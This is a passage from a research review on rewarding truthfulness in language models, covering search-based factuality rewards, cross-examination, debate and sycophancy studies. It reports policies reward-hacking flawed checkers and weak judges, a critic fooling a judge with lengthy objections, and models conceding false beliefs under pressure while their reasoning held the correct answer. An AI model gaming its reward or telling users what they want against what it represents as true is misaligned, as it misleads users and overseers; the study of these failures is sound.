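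Developers often can't see this happening, because the flawed check is their only measure of success. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks that have an exact checker. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately flawed checkers and scored every answer with the exact one. One overly generous checker reduced the true reward in every repeat of the experiment, though not always significantly, and another reduced it more. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) finds in simulations that a checker can accept a growing share of answers while fewer of them are correct, and that auditing more of the accepted errors makes them less common by the end of training.

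### Scoring an answer by searching for sources

Most factual answers have no key and can't be run as a program. Developers can instead compare them with published sources, usually in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, such as "viruses cause colds" and "antibiotics shorten a cold by two days".
2. A program searches for each claim and collects relevant passages.
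3. A language model reads the passages and labels each claim as supported or unsupported.
4. A formula combines the labels into a reward.

The obvious reward formula is the share of claims that the sources support, but training on it alone would favour answers that make only a few safe claims. An answer with three safe claims, such as "colds are common", earns 1.0. An answer with ten claims, eight of them supported, earns 0.8, although it contains more than twice as many supported facts.

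Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) at Meta designed a reward to avoid this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. With F supported claims out of T in total, an answer earns

F / (T + 1) + λ · ln(1 + F) + μ · R

The logarithm rewards detail, with diminishing returns. R is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one that the original model gave, and 0 otherwise. It is there to reward relevance and general quality. Leaving R aside, the formula scores the two answers as follows:

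| Reward | Eight of ten claims supported | Three of three claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F / (T + 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| With detail, λ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| With detail, λ = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The reward for detail makes the detailed answer win only at the larger weight, but the answer can also win through relevance. With μ = 0.1 and no reward for detail, the detailed answer earns 0.83 if the judge prefers it to the original model's answer, while the short answer earns 0.75 if the judge doesn't prefer it to the original model's answer.

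Another problem is that a model rewarded for detail but not relevance can pad its answers with correct facts that don't address the question. In an early run, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

### What search-based rewards change

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, first on its own best-supported answers and then with different versions of the reward. They averaged the results over six sets of factual questions:

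| Reward used in training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main model was rewarded for support and relevance, but not for detail. Its share of unsupported claims fell from 55% to 32%, while the number of supported claims per answer rose by 23%. Rewarding support alone made answers less useful, apparently because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. Surprisingly, it didn't make answers less detailed in this comparison.

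These results depend on models that extract and label the claims. Training and evaluation used different models, which reduces the risk that the policy merely learned one judge's quirks, but both used the same search-based method, and no people checked the results.

A simpler reward gives 1 if the retrieved pages contradict nothing in the answer and 0 otherwise. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. The share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 76% to 46%. The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in false claims.

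On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model could reply "I don't know", and training raised the share of questions it answered this way from about 8% to 55%. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of the total, and right answers from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers made the trained model answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, almost the same as the original model's 20.2%. The model seems to have learned when to hold back an answer without learning new facts.

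This reward alone didn't keep answers useful. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, the policy learned to give very short replies. The researchers also stopped training if a score for general ability fell by more than 10%.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss of content in *From Refuse to Richness*, which gave an answer a reward of 1 only when every sentence had support. For Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but the average number of factual claims fell from 16.0 to 11.7. Coverage of a checklist of important points fell from 0.46 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share of fully supported answers rose more, from 21% to 51%, but the number of claims fell by more than half and the checklist score fell from 0.36 to 0.16.

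They then gave half of the reward for full support, 40% for covering the checklist and 10% for relevance. Qwen3-4B now made 24.9 claims per answer and its checklist score rose to 0.50, but only 27% of its answers were fully supported. Rewarding the checklist alone raised the number of claims to 36.0 per answer and cut the share of fully supported answers to 10%.

The contradiction-based reward kept more of what was useful, perhaps because it let the model make true claims that the search couldn't confirm. But the two teams also used different prompts, measures and training settings, so the reward may not explain the difference.

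### When the sources or the search are wrong

A reward for support and a reward for avoiding contradiction fail in different ways when the search finds little. Suppose a model writes that an obscure chemist was born in Leeds, and no page mentions her birthplace. The reward for support penalizes the claim even if it is true, while the reward for avoiding contradiction does not penalize it even if the model invented it. Chen, Asai and colleagues excluded training questions for which they found fewer than three documents, so their results mostly concern well-documented subjects.

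Checking claims one at a time can also miss a false impression. *EAVer* (2026), which proposes a more connected way to check long answers, notes that most existing systems treat each claim largely in isolation. For example, a model could write that most people who take antibiotics for a cold feel better within ten days. This is true, but it is also true of people who don't take them, and a reader may conclude that the antibiotics helped.

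The model that labels the claims may ignore the pages and rely on what it learned in training. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) address this in *FARCA* by estimating how much each label depends on the key evidence and giving less weight to labels that depend on it less. If the model would label a claim true whatever the page contained, the label adds little to what a model could produce without searching. The weighting doesn't help when the page itself is wrong, because a label that follows a mistaken health website will still look reliable.

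### Where people still decide

Someone has to choose the sources, and this choice can determine the reward. Wikipedia, the open web and a medical database may give different answers about the same treatment. People also write the tests and answer keys, or choose the model that writes them. Having a model write the tests doesn't ensure that they are correct. In one study of software repair that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests written by a language model were defective.

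Many requests also have no answer that a tool can look up. Other researchers classed 241 of AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions from real users, or about 30%, as fact-seeking. That share is only a rough guide to how much tools could cover, since some of the other instructions may involve code or arithmetic, and some fact-seeking ones may be hard to check. Requests for advice often combine facts that a search can check with a judgement about what matters most.

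For such questions, developers sometimes have a language model grade the answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two graders on medical and scientific questions. The weaker one agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the stronger one on 92%. With the weaker grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Gupta and Joshi report that in medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that the weaker grader credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

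Human preferences also remain in rewards built around facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines its factual reward with a score from a preference reward model to keep answers readable. The relevance term in the Meta experiment serves a similar purpose, although a language model judges the answers. Both scores might favor pleasing answers, but the factual term can offset this on claims the search covers.

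A judge that predicts people's choices more accurately may still not be safe to train against. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues compared two judges that picked the better answer about equally often, 74% to 75% of the time on one test. On that test, the first judge gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, such as praising a bulleted list when the answer was better for its empathy. The second did so for 40%. A policy trained with the first judge got much worse, while one trained with the second kept improving. With only two judges, the comparison can't show that the unsound reasons caused the difference.

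### Whether truthfulness carries over to unchecked questions

If tools can grade only some questions, it matters a lot whether training a model on those questions also makes it more truthful on the others, as the truth view predicts.

The evidence from mathematics and code is discouraging. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two reasoning models trained heavily on problems with checkable answers to similar models without that training. In long factual answers, sources supported 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3% of QwQ-32B's, compared with 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B. QwQ gave more supported facts in total than Qwen-2.5, so part of its lower score may come from attempting more, but R1 gave fewer than V3.

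The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code neglected factual accuracy. They compared finished models that also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that verifiable rewards caused the decline. But it is evidence against the idea that training a model to solve checkable problems will make it truthful in general. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes rewarding each reasoning step that the evidence supports, as well as the final answer. This extends the check to the reasoning itself instead of relying on truthfulness to transfer from other tasks.

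Training on factual questions carries over better to other factual questions. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had a model check each of its claims against Wikipedia and rewarded it for being correct and informative. They trained it only on questions from HotpotQA, which often require combining several facts, and then tested it on biographies. The accuracy of claims in the biographies rose from 49% to 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 47% to 52% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of this gain may come from declining harder requests, since the share of requests the models responded to fell from 84% to 79% for Llama and from 73% to 59% for Qwen.

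Chen, Asai and colleagues trained a model on ordinary chat requests and found that it gave fewer wrong answers on PopQA, which is further evidence of transfer. A habit of admitting ignorance seems to transfer more easily than knowledge does, which makes sense if the model already represents how likely it is to be right.

None of these experiments separates the truth view from the approval view, because the researchers tested the models on questions that sources or answer keys could settle. A model that reports what it represents as true would do well on such questions, and so would a model that predicts what a search will find. The two models would answer differently when the available pages repeat a falsehood and the model has learned that it is false. Researchers could collect questions of this kind from specialists, keep them out of training, and see whether a search-based reward makes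 the model's answers more accurate or closer to the mistaken pages.

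## Whether cross-examination exposes false answers

Search is little help with a claim that no page mentions, and it can mislead when the pages are wrong. A judge can still question the model that made the claim, as a lawyer questions a witness. A witness who saw a car accident can describe the weather, the traffic lights and the driver's coat from memory, but one who invented the accident has to make up each detail, and these may conflict with each other or with something the court already knows.

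A conflict between statements doesn't show which one is false, whether it comes from cross-examination or from the consistency checks described earlier. But a cross-examiner hears each answer before choosing the next question, so they can keep pressing on whatever seems weakest.

Suppose an examiner asks a model seven questions about a claim it has made. Each question has a 20% chance of producing a contradiction if the claim is a guess, and a 2% chance if it is true, because the model sometimes makes mistakes about related facts. Seven questions then expose 79% of the guesses and wrongly discredit 13% of the true claims. These figures assume that the questions are independent. A model that has learned a false claim along with other claims that fit it may answer all seven without contradicting itself.

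### One model questioning another

In 2023 Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, turned the courtroom method into a procedure for two language models. The examinee makes a claim and the examiner tries to find out whether it is true. They can be two copies of the same model with different instructions. The examination has three stages:

1. The examiner receives the claim and writes questions about it, which the examinee answers one at a time.
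2. The examiner reads the answers and says whether it has follow-up questions. This repeats until it has none, or for at most five turns.
3. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

In one example, the examinee claimed that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. The examiner asked who the god of marriage was, who Zeus's wife was, and whether other gods were associated with marriage. This time the examinee answered that Hymenaeus was the god of marriage and Hera was the goddess of marriage. After a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, the examiner rejected the original claim.

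Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of four collections. LAMA and PopQA cover simple facts about people, places and works, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions contains queries from real users. They measured precision, the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall, the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. The table shows the results when GPT-3 examined itself three times and the majority verdict counted. The last column is calculated from the others.

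| Questions | Claims that were false | Precision | Recall | False claims among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 20.2% | 80.7% | 77.9% | about 6% |
| TriviaQA | 25.8% | 83.1% | 72.1% | about 9% |
| Natural Questions | 49.9% | 79.3% | 76.8% | about 22% |
| PopQA | 56.1% | 82.2% | 71.4% | about 31% |

Just asking GPT-3 whether it was sure caught only 18% to 23% of its false claims, so the cross-examination questions made a large difference. But how far an accepted claim could be trusted depended on how often the model was wrong. On PopQA, nearly a third of the claims that passed three examinations were false, and the examiner also rejected about a fifth of the true claims.

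Follow-up questions may have helped less than Cohen and colleagues suggest. They report that recall fell by 6% to 10% when follow-ups were removed, but they compare that version with a majority vote over three examinations. A single examination with follow-ups did little better than the version without them on three of the four collections. If the version without follow-ups also used a single examination, most of the apparent benefit came from voting.

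The researchers also had the models produce false answers on purpose, such as a claim that Wanlockhead, a Scottish village, is the highest village in France. GPT-3 rejected 76% to 98% of its own deliberate falsehoods by majority vote, and on three of the four collections it caught far more of these than of its ordinary mistakes. The argument from law predicts this result, because a model that has learned the right answer tends to give it when asked a related question, unless something makes it stay consistent with the false one. Nothing did so in this experiment because the examinee had not been trained to defend its false answers.

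Ordinary mistakes were harder to expose when the examinee got the related facts wrong too. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six). When the examiner asked for the number of vertices, the examinee again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each, which is true of a cube. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found wrong answers of this kind in about 80% of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim. They suggest that the model had sometimes learned a set of false facts that agree with each other.

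These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the percentages are out of date. The experiment used cross-examination only to detect errors. If developers used the examiner's verdict as a reward, training would favor consistent answers from the examinee, whether or not they were true. An examiner rewarded for finding flaws might still catch the false ones as the examinee improved, which is the idea behind debate.

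### An opponent who gains from finding the flaw

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method in 2018. Two models argue for opposite conclusions in front of a judge, and one model's reward rises as the other's falls. Their central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The liar has to defend every part of the argument, while the opponent only has to find one part that is wrong. The judge can then check only that part.

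Suppose an answer rests on 20 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check only one. A judge who picks a step at random finds the false step 5% of the time. If an opponent correctly points out the false step in 80% of such answers, and the judge picks at random in the rest, the judge finds it 81% of the time.

The opponent in a debate resembles the critic models described earlier, which developers train to write good critiques, but its reward depends directly on whether the judge rejects the answer. The model that wrote the answer also trains against this opponent.

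### When judges gain from a debate

Researchers first tested debate without any training, by checking whether judges reached the right verdict more often after hearing a debate. These studies usually compare debate with a single advocate who argues unopposed for an answer that may be right or wrong. Many use questions about long stories, which the debaters can read and quote from, while the judge sees only the quotations and the arguments.

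Results differ from study to study, according to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In early experiments, debates of one or two turns between people didn't make human judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that it helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found less consistent benefits on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

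The pattern makes sense if a debate mainly transfers information. A judge who can't read the story learns from a genuine quotation, and an opponent can supply the quotation that a single advocate left out. If the judge already has the whole problem, the debaters can add only reasoning, which doesn't help unless they reason better than the judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution and another criticized it. The debate improved the judge's verdicts only when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and further rounds of rebuttal made the verdicts neither better nor worse.

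That last result doesn't fit the theory well. If debate works by refuting lies, the exchange of arguments should help the judge see which side is right. But the same pattern would appear if the judge mostly adopted the critic's opinion, because the verdicts would then be about as accurate as the critic. In these experiments, debate may have worked more like a second opinion from a better-informed colleague than like a cross-examination. Elasky and colleagues describe debate as a targeted tool for problems with checkable answers, and warn against assuming that it works in vaguer fields.

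### Debate as a training reward

Even if debate adds little to a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, it could still be valuable in training, when the policy is learning to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition-style mathematics problems, with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as the policy and a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

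In the debate version, the policy first wrote a solution as "Alice" and then a critique as "Bob". The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. In the ordinary version, the judge read only Alice's solution. A third version rewarded Alice for matching the correct answer, which gave a rough upper limit.

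| Reward | Best accuracy on problems held out from training |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Match with the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the other two versions, a modest gain of two percentage points. The researchers put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the policy was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held roughly steady for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point gain suggests, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there.

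The improvement depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost all problems, apparently because length impressed the judge. The researchers therefore penalized critiques that exceeded a set length, and found that limits of up to 150 words worked. They think fooling the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without a restriction of this kind.

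When they replaced the judge with an even weaker one, the policy learned to fool it sooner, but adding a rebuttal by Alice offset this. Rebuttals had no effect in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. Perhaps they matter more during training, when the critic is also learning to write misleading objections that need answering.

Results from other experiments are mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the policy's solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the model, which led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning. Another 2026 study, by Gould and colleagues, imitated training by selecting the best of many critiques. Having a critic made the judge more accurate, but selecting for more persuasive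 critiques added little.

Mathematics also suits debate, because a critic can point to a line of algebra and the judge can rework it. No person judged these solutions, and none of the problems had a wrong answer that people would want to hear. The experiment is good evidence that an opponent can slow a policy's exploitation of a weak judge, which supports the oversight view. It is much weaker evidence about health advice or history, where objections are harder to settle.

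### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell assumes that the opponent can find the flaw. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described cases where the opponent can't, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion. At least one step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which one. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, perhaps from separate reasoning that the judge can't follow, but can't win by pointing to the error.

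Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one is false, and the steps all look equally plausible. An honest opponent who can challenge only one step picks the false one 0.1% of the time. In the other 99.9% of debates, the judge checks the challenged step, finds it sound, and decides in favor of the liar.

The honest debater could say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument of 1,000 steps. A judge who accepts this objection will therefore reject long arguments whether they are right or wrong, while one who ignores it will accept the false ones. More capable debaters don't necessarily help, since a more capable liar may also construct arguments whose flaws are harder to find, even without knowing where those flaws are.

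Jonah Brown-Cohen, who also worked on the DeepMind experiment, and his colleagues responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. It spares the honest side from having to locate the flaw:

1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that would support it.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
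4. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check.

In the example, an honest estimator can give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% probability of being correct. If the errors are independent, the probability that every step is correct is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the estimator casts doubt on the conclusion without knowing which step is wrong. If the prover doesn't know which step is wrong either, it can't reliably pick a step whose estimate is too high, or one whose estimate is too low. The estimator loses only if the prover can predict its mistakes, and an estimator with similar computing power can learn to avoid predictable mistakes.

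The main assumption is that true claims have stable arguments, meaning arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities of the steps. The 1,000-step argument is unstable. If the estimator had put each step at 99.99% instead of 99.9%, the conclusion's probability would have been 90% instead of 37%, although hardly anyone could tell those two estimates apart. An honest prover therefore can't count on winning with a long chain in which every step is essential, even if every step is correct. An argument with several separate lines of support does better, because it can survive some doubt about each one.

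It isn't clear how many true claims have stable arguments. A diagnosis that rests on three independent tests probably has one, while a long legal argument or an original proof may not. The protocol also needs a judge who is right about the simple claims that end the debate. If the judge shares a common misconception about one of them, the debaters have nothing more reliable to appeal to. The theorem also assumes debaters who play well, and it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them.

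### Surviving questions and being stubborn

Cross-examination favours true answers only if true answers survive it more often than false ones do. Bayes' rule gives the effect exactly:

odds that a surviving answer is true = odds before questioning × P(a true answer survives) / P(a false answer survives)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. Under questioning, the first gives up 30% of its true answers and 80% of its false ones. It therefore keeps true answers at 3.5 times the rate of false ones (0.7/0.2), and 89% of its surviving answers are true. The second gives up 5% of its true answers and 10% of its false ones. Its ratio is only about 1.06 (0.95/0.90), and 71% of its surviving answers are true. A sycophancy test that counted only abandoned true answers would rank the second model higher, although questioning it reveals very little about which answers are false.

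*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) criticizes some earlier studies for reporting separately how often models give in to false objections and how often they accept valid ones, even though a model that concedes less lowers both rates. The paper cites a finding that having models reason step by step or reflect on their answers reduced wrongful concessions only by also blocking valid corrections. A reward for withstanding questions would have the same weakness, because a model could earn it in full by never changing its answer.

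Some evidence suggests that models abandon false answers more easily than true ones. In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), which put models under pressure over several turns, the rate at which they changed initially wrong answers reached 50% by the fourth turn, compared with about 10% for initially right ones. At those rates, right answers would survive 1.8 times as often as wrong ones (0.9/0.5), so a model that was right on 70% of its initial answers would be right on about 81% of those it kept.

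A model that changes its answer under questioning hasn't necessarily corrected it. *Not One Belief* (2026) finds that challenges without any content make models abandon correct answers, while neither challenges nor repeated questions correct wrong ones. If models under pressure often swap one wrong answer for another, an examiner could treat a change as a warning but would be unwise to record the new answer as true.

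Models are also more likely to keep a true answer under pressure when they can easily check it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models over three turns of pressure to accept a user's wrong answer. They almost never adopted it on well-established facts that they could check in one step. The researchers also used logic puzzles, asking two questions about the same list of clues, one with an answer that was easy to verify and one with an answer that was hard to verify. All eight models gave in more often on the harder question, by between 7 and 43 percentage points. Models adopted the user's answer 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough to refute it, and 48% of the time when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues.

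True answers hold up well under cross-examination on simple facts, which a rater or a search could have checked anyway, but badly on questions that need long reasoning, where the judge most needs another test. This is a serious problem for using cross-examination as a training signal.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Texas A&M University and the University of Cincinnati, applied pressure for much longer. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who was sure of a false belief and wrote a new argument in response to each reply, for up to 25 turns. The factual test used 100 questions that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Another 100 questions assumed a stereotype. The study recorded a collapse only when a model stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice, so partial concessions didn't count.

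The middle columns below leave out questions that a model got wrong at the start, and are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Factual questions wrong from the start | True answers abandoned within 5 turns | True answers abandoned within 25 turns | Stereotype accepted within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 23% | 64% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 40% | 73% | 21% |
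| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 46% | 91% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 48% | 97% | 62% |

A judge who accepted only answers that lasted 25 turns would therefore have rejected most of these models' true answers. The researchers think the models held up better on stereotypes because developers train them directly to refuse stereotypes, whereas no comparable training teaches them to hold on to a correct fact. If so, whether an answer survives pressure depends partly on whether developers have trained the model to defend it.

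A model's position also weakened more often when the simulated user appealed to emotion (44% of turns) than when the user simply insisted (22%) or made a fallacious logical argument (20%). The simulated user chose its own tactics, so some of the difference may come from when it used them. Still, the difference suggests that models often gave way for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

The researchers could read some of the reasoning that three of the four commercial models above, and a small open model, produced before replying. In 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply omitted it. These models apparently had the right answer available but gave the user a different one, as the approval view would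 predict. The finding depends on another model's reading of the reasoning, and written reasoning may not show how a model reached its reply.

Tang and colleagues didn't question any false answers for comparison, so the survival ratio can't be calculated from their results. Their simulated user was much more aggressive than a careful examiner would be. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's on 88 of 100 turns, but it may have judged its own replies differently from those of other models.

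Simply repeating a false claim has less effect than more inventive pressure. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment that repeated each of 100 false statements 50 times to seven models, all now old. The models affirmed the false statements in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their replies. ChatGPT 3.5, the worst of them, affirmed 3 of the 100 statements after the first prompt and 18 after the fiftieth.

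Newer commercial models may also be harder to sway in short exchanges. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports other work by the same two universities, presented at the language-technology conference EMNLP, in which repeated pressure made chatbots endorse obvious falsehoods. In TWiT's own informal test, however, GPT-6 kept giving the correct capital of Australia and kept saying that 51 is not prime when challenged three times on each. This doesn't conflict with the results from Tang and colleagues, because three challenges on each of two easy facts are a much milder test than 25 turns of argument.

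### Asking questions without applying pressure

An examiner can partly avoid this problem by asking the questions in separate conversations. In the repetition experiment, the researchers showed each model its own false replies in a fresh conversation, without the earlier insistence. Most models corrected them, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had made only four such errors, corrected none. If a model changes its answer under pressure but returns to the original in a fresh conversation, the change was probably a concession. An answer that stays the same in both is what the model has learned, though it may still be false.

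Developers might also look for signs of concession in the model's internal representations. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim despite answering correctly when asked neutrally, from genuine agreement with a user who is right. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes research presented at EMNLP in October 2026 that found separate internal representations for flattery, sycophantic agreement and well-founded agreement. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each one without much effect on the other two.

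If such a signal proved reliable, an examiner could discount cases where a model abandoned an answer merely to please, and count only those where it had a reason. The signal would not help identify a false answer that the model represents as true, because a model that keeps such an answer isn't trying to please anyone.

### Judges who can be out-argued

The people who judge debates also have limits. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions, so a judge may hear arguments from systems that are better at changing minds than anyone the judge has met. The 2023 finding that GPT-4 debated poorly is therefore a bad guide to current models.

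A simple model shows why this needn't be fatal to debate. Suppose the judge's choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with

P(honest side wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t + h − d))

where t is the advantage of having the truth on one's side, h is the honest debater's skill and d is the dishonest debater's. If both sides are equally skilled, h and d cancel, and an advantage of t = 1 lets the honest side win 73% of the time, however persuasive the two of them are. If the dishonest debater is better by 1.5, the honest side wins only 38% of the time. With a single advocate nobody offsets the advocate's skill at all, so the danger from persuasive models is greatest there.

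Training one model to play both sides, as in the DeepMind experiment, should keep their general abilities equal, but one role can still be harder than the other. Bob won almost every time when there was no word limit, which shows that the same model could be better at attacking a solution than at defending one.

The advantage t may also shrink as the debaters improve. It exists because the judge can check a decisive point once someone has singled it out. If the arguments become too technical for the judge to check anything, t approaches zero and the true answer wins an evenly matched debate only half the time. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that debaters more capable than their judge could invert the training signal and reinforce sophisticated errors that the judge finds plausible. In that case t would be negative, because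 the false answer is easier to make convincing. The survey gives no data on how often this happens.

A model that is good at changing opinions may not be as good at making a judge accept a false claim, particularly when an opponent can object. An experiment could test this by having highly persuasive models defend both true and false positions before the same human judges, with and without an opponent, on questions where the researchers know the answer. So far, the main defence tried in training is a word limit, which also restricts honest critics. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error clearly.

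## Confident errors that pass every check

The four signals might miss different errors, so that together they catch nearly everything, or they might all miss the same ones. Much depends on whether the model keeps giving the same false answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Unstable guesses like these are easy to catch because the answer changes when the question is repeated. Repeating the question doesn't expose a stable error, which is a false answer that a model keeps giving with the same coherent supporting claims.

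Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen a person's birthday can only guess it. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A stable error can instead come from a falsehood that the training text repeats many times.

### What questioning removes and what it leaves

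Suppose that of a model's 1,000 answers, 800 are right, 140 are wrong, unstable guesses, and 60 are stable errors. An examiner questions the model about each answer and flags the ones that seem false.

| | Right answers | Unstable guesses | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before questioning | 800 | 140 | 60 |
| Share flagged | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| Left after questioning | 760 | 21 | 54 |

Errors fall from 20% of all answers to about 9% of those that pass (75 of 835), so the questioning is worth doing. But stable errors make up 72% of the remaining errors, up from 30%, and another round of questions would miss most of them too.

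Adding more checks helps less than one might expect. Suppose four checks have these same rates and fail independently. On average, fewer than one guess passes all four, but about 39 stable errors also pass, and the checks reject 148 right answers. Errors make up 5.7% of the answers that pass. If the later checks miss the same stable errors as the first, that share is about 8%.

Suppose a developer uses the examiner's verdict as the reward, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag. A right answer earns 0.95 on average, a stable error 0.90 and a guess 0.15. A model that replaces a guess with the right answer gains 0.80, and one that replaces it with a false answer it can defend gains 0.75. The reward therefore strongly discourages guessing but barely favors the truth over a defensible error. If the model doesn't know a chemist's birthplace, it may also be easier to learn one false town, with a school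 and a street to match, than to find the true one. A correct guess wouldn't necessarily do any better under questioning than a wrong one, because the model has learned no related facts to support it.

Training would hardly change existing stable errors. Suppose a model gives a false answer to some question 95% of the time and the true one 5% of the time. The true answer's share rises only to about 5.5% under the reweighting formula for idealized training, with an optimization pressure of β = 2. Its share could even fall, because the examiner may flag the true answer more often if it conflicts with other false claims the model makes. If the true answer passes only half the time, training cuts its share to about 2.3%.

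### Four ways for an answer to pass

Some false answers pass because the model, the rater and the sources all repeat a misconception, as could happen with the folk belief about antibiotics. The claim that the sun looks yellow from space could also pass all four checks. It looks white from space, but a search may return pages that call it a yellow dwarf, the astronomers' name for its class.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) showed how common such answers once were. The best version of GPT-3 gave false but informative answers to 42% of the paper's 817 questions, compared with 6% for people. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and other post-training make models less likely to repeat popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This supports the truth view, since training on ratings can correct a misconception that the raters don't share.

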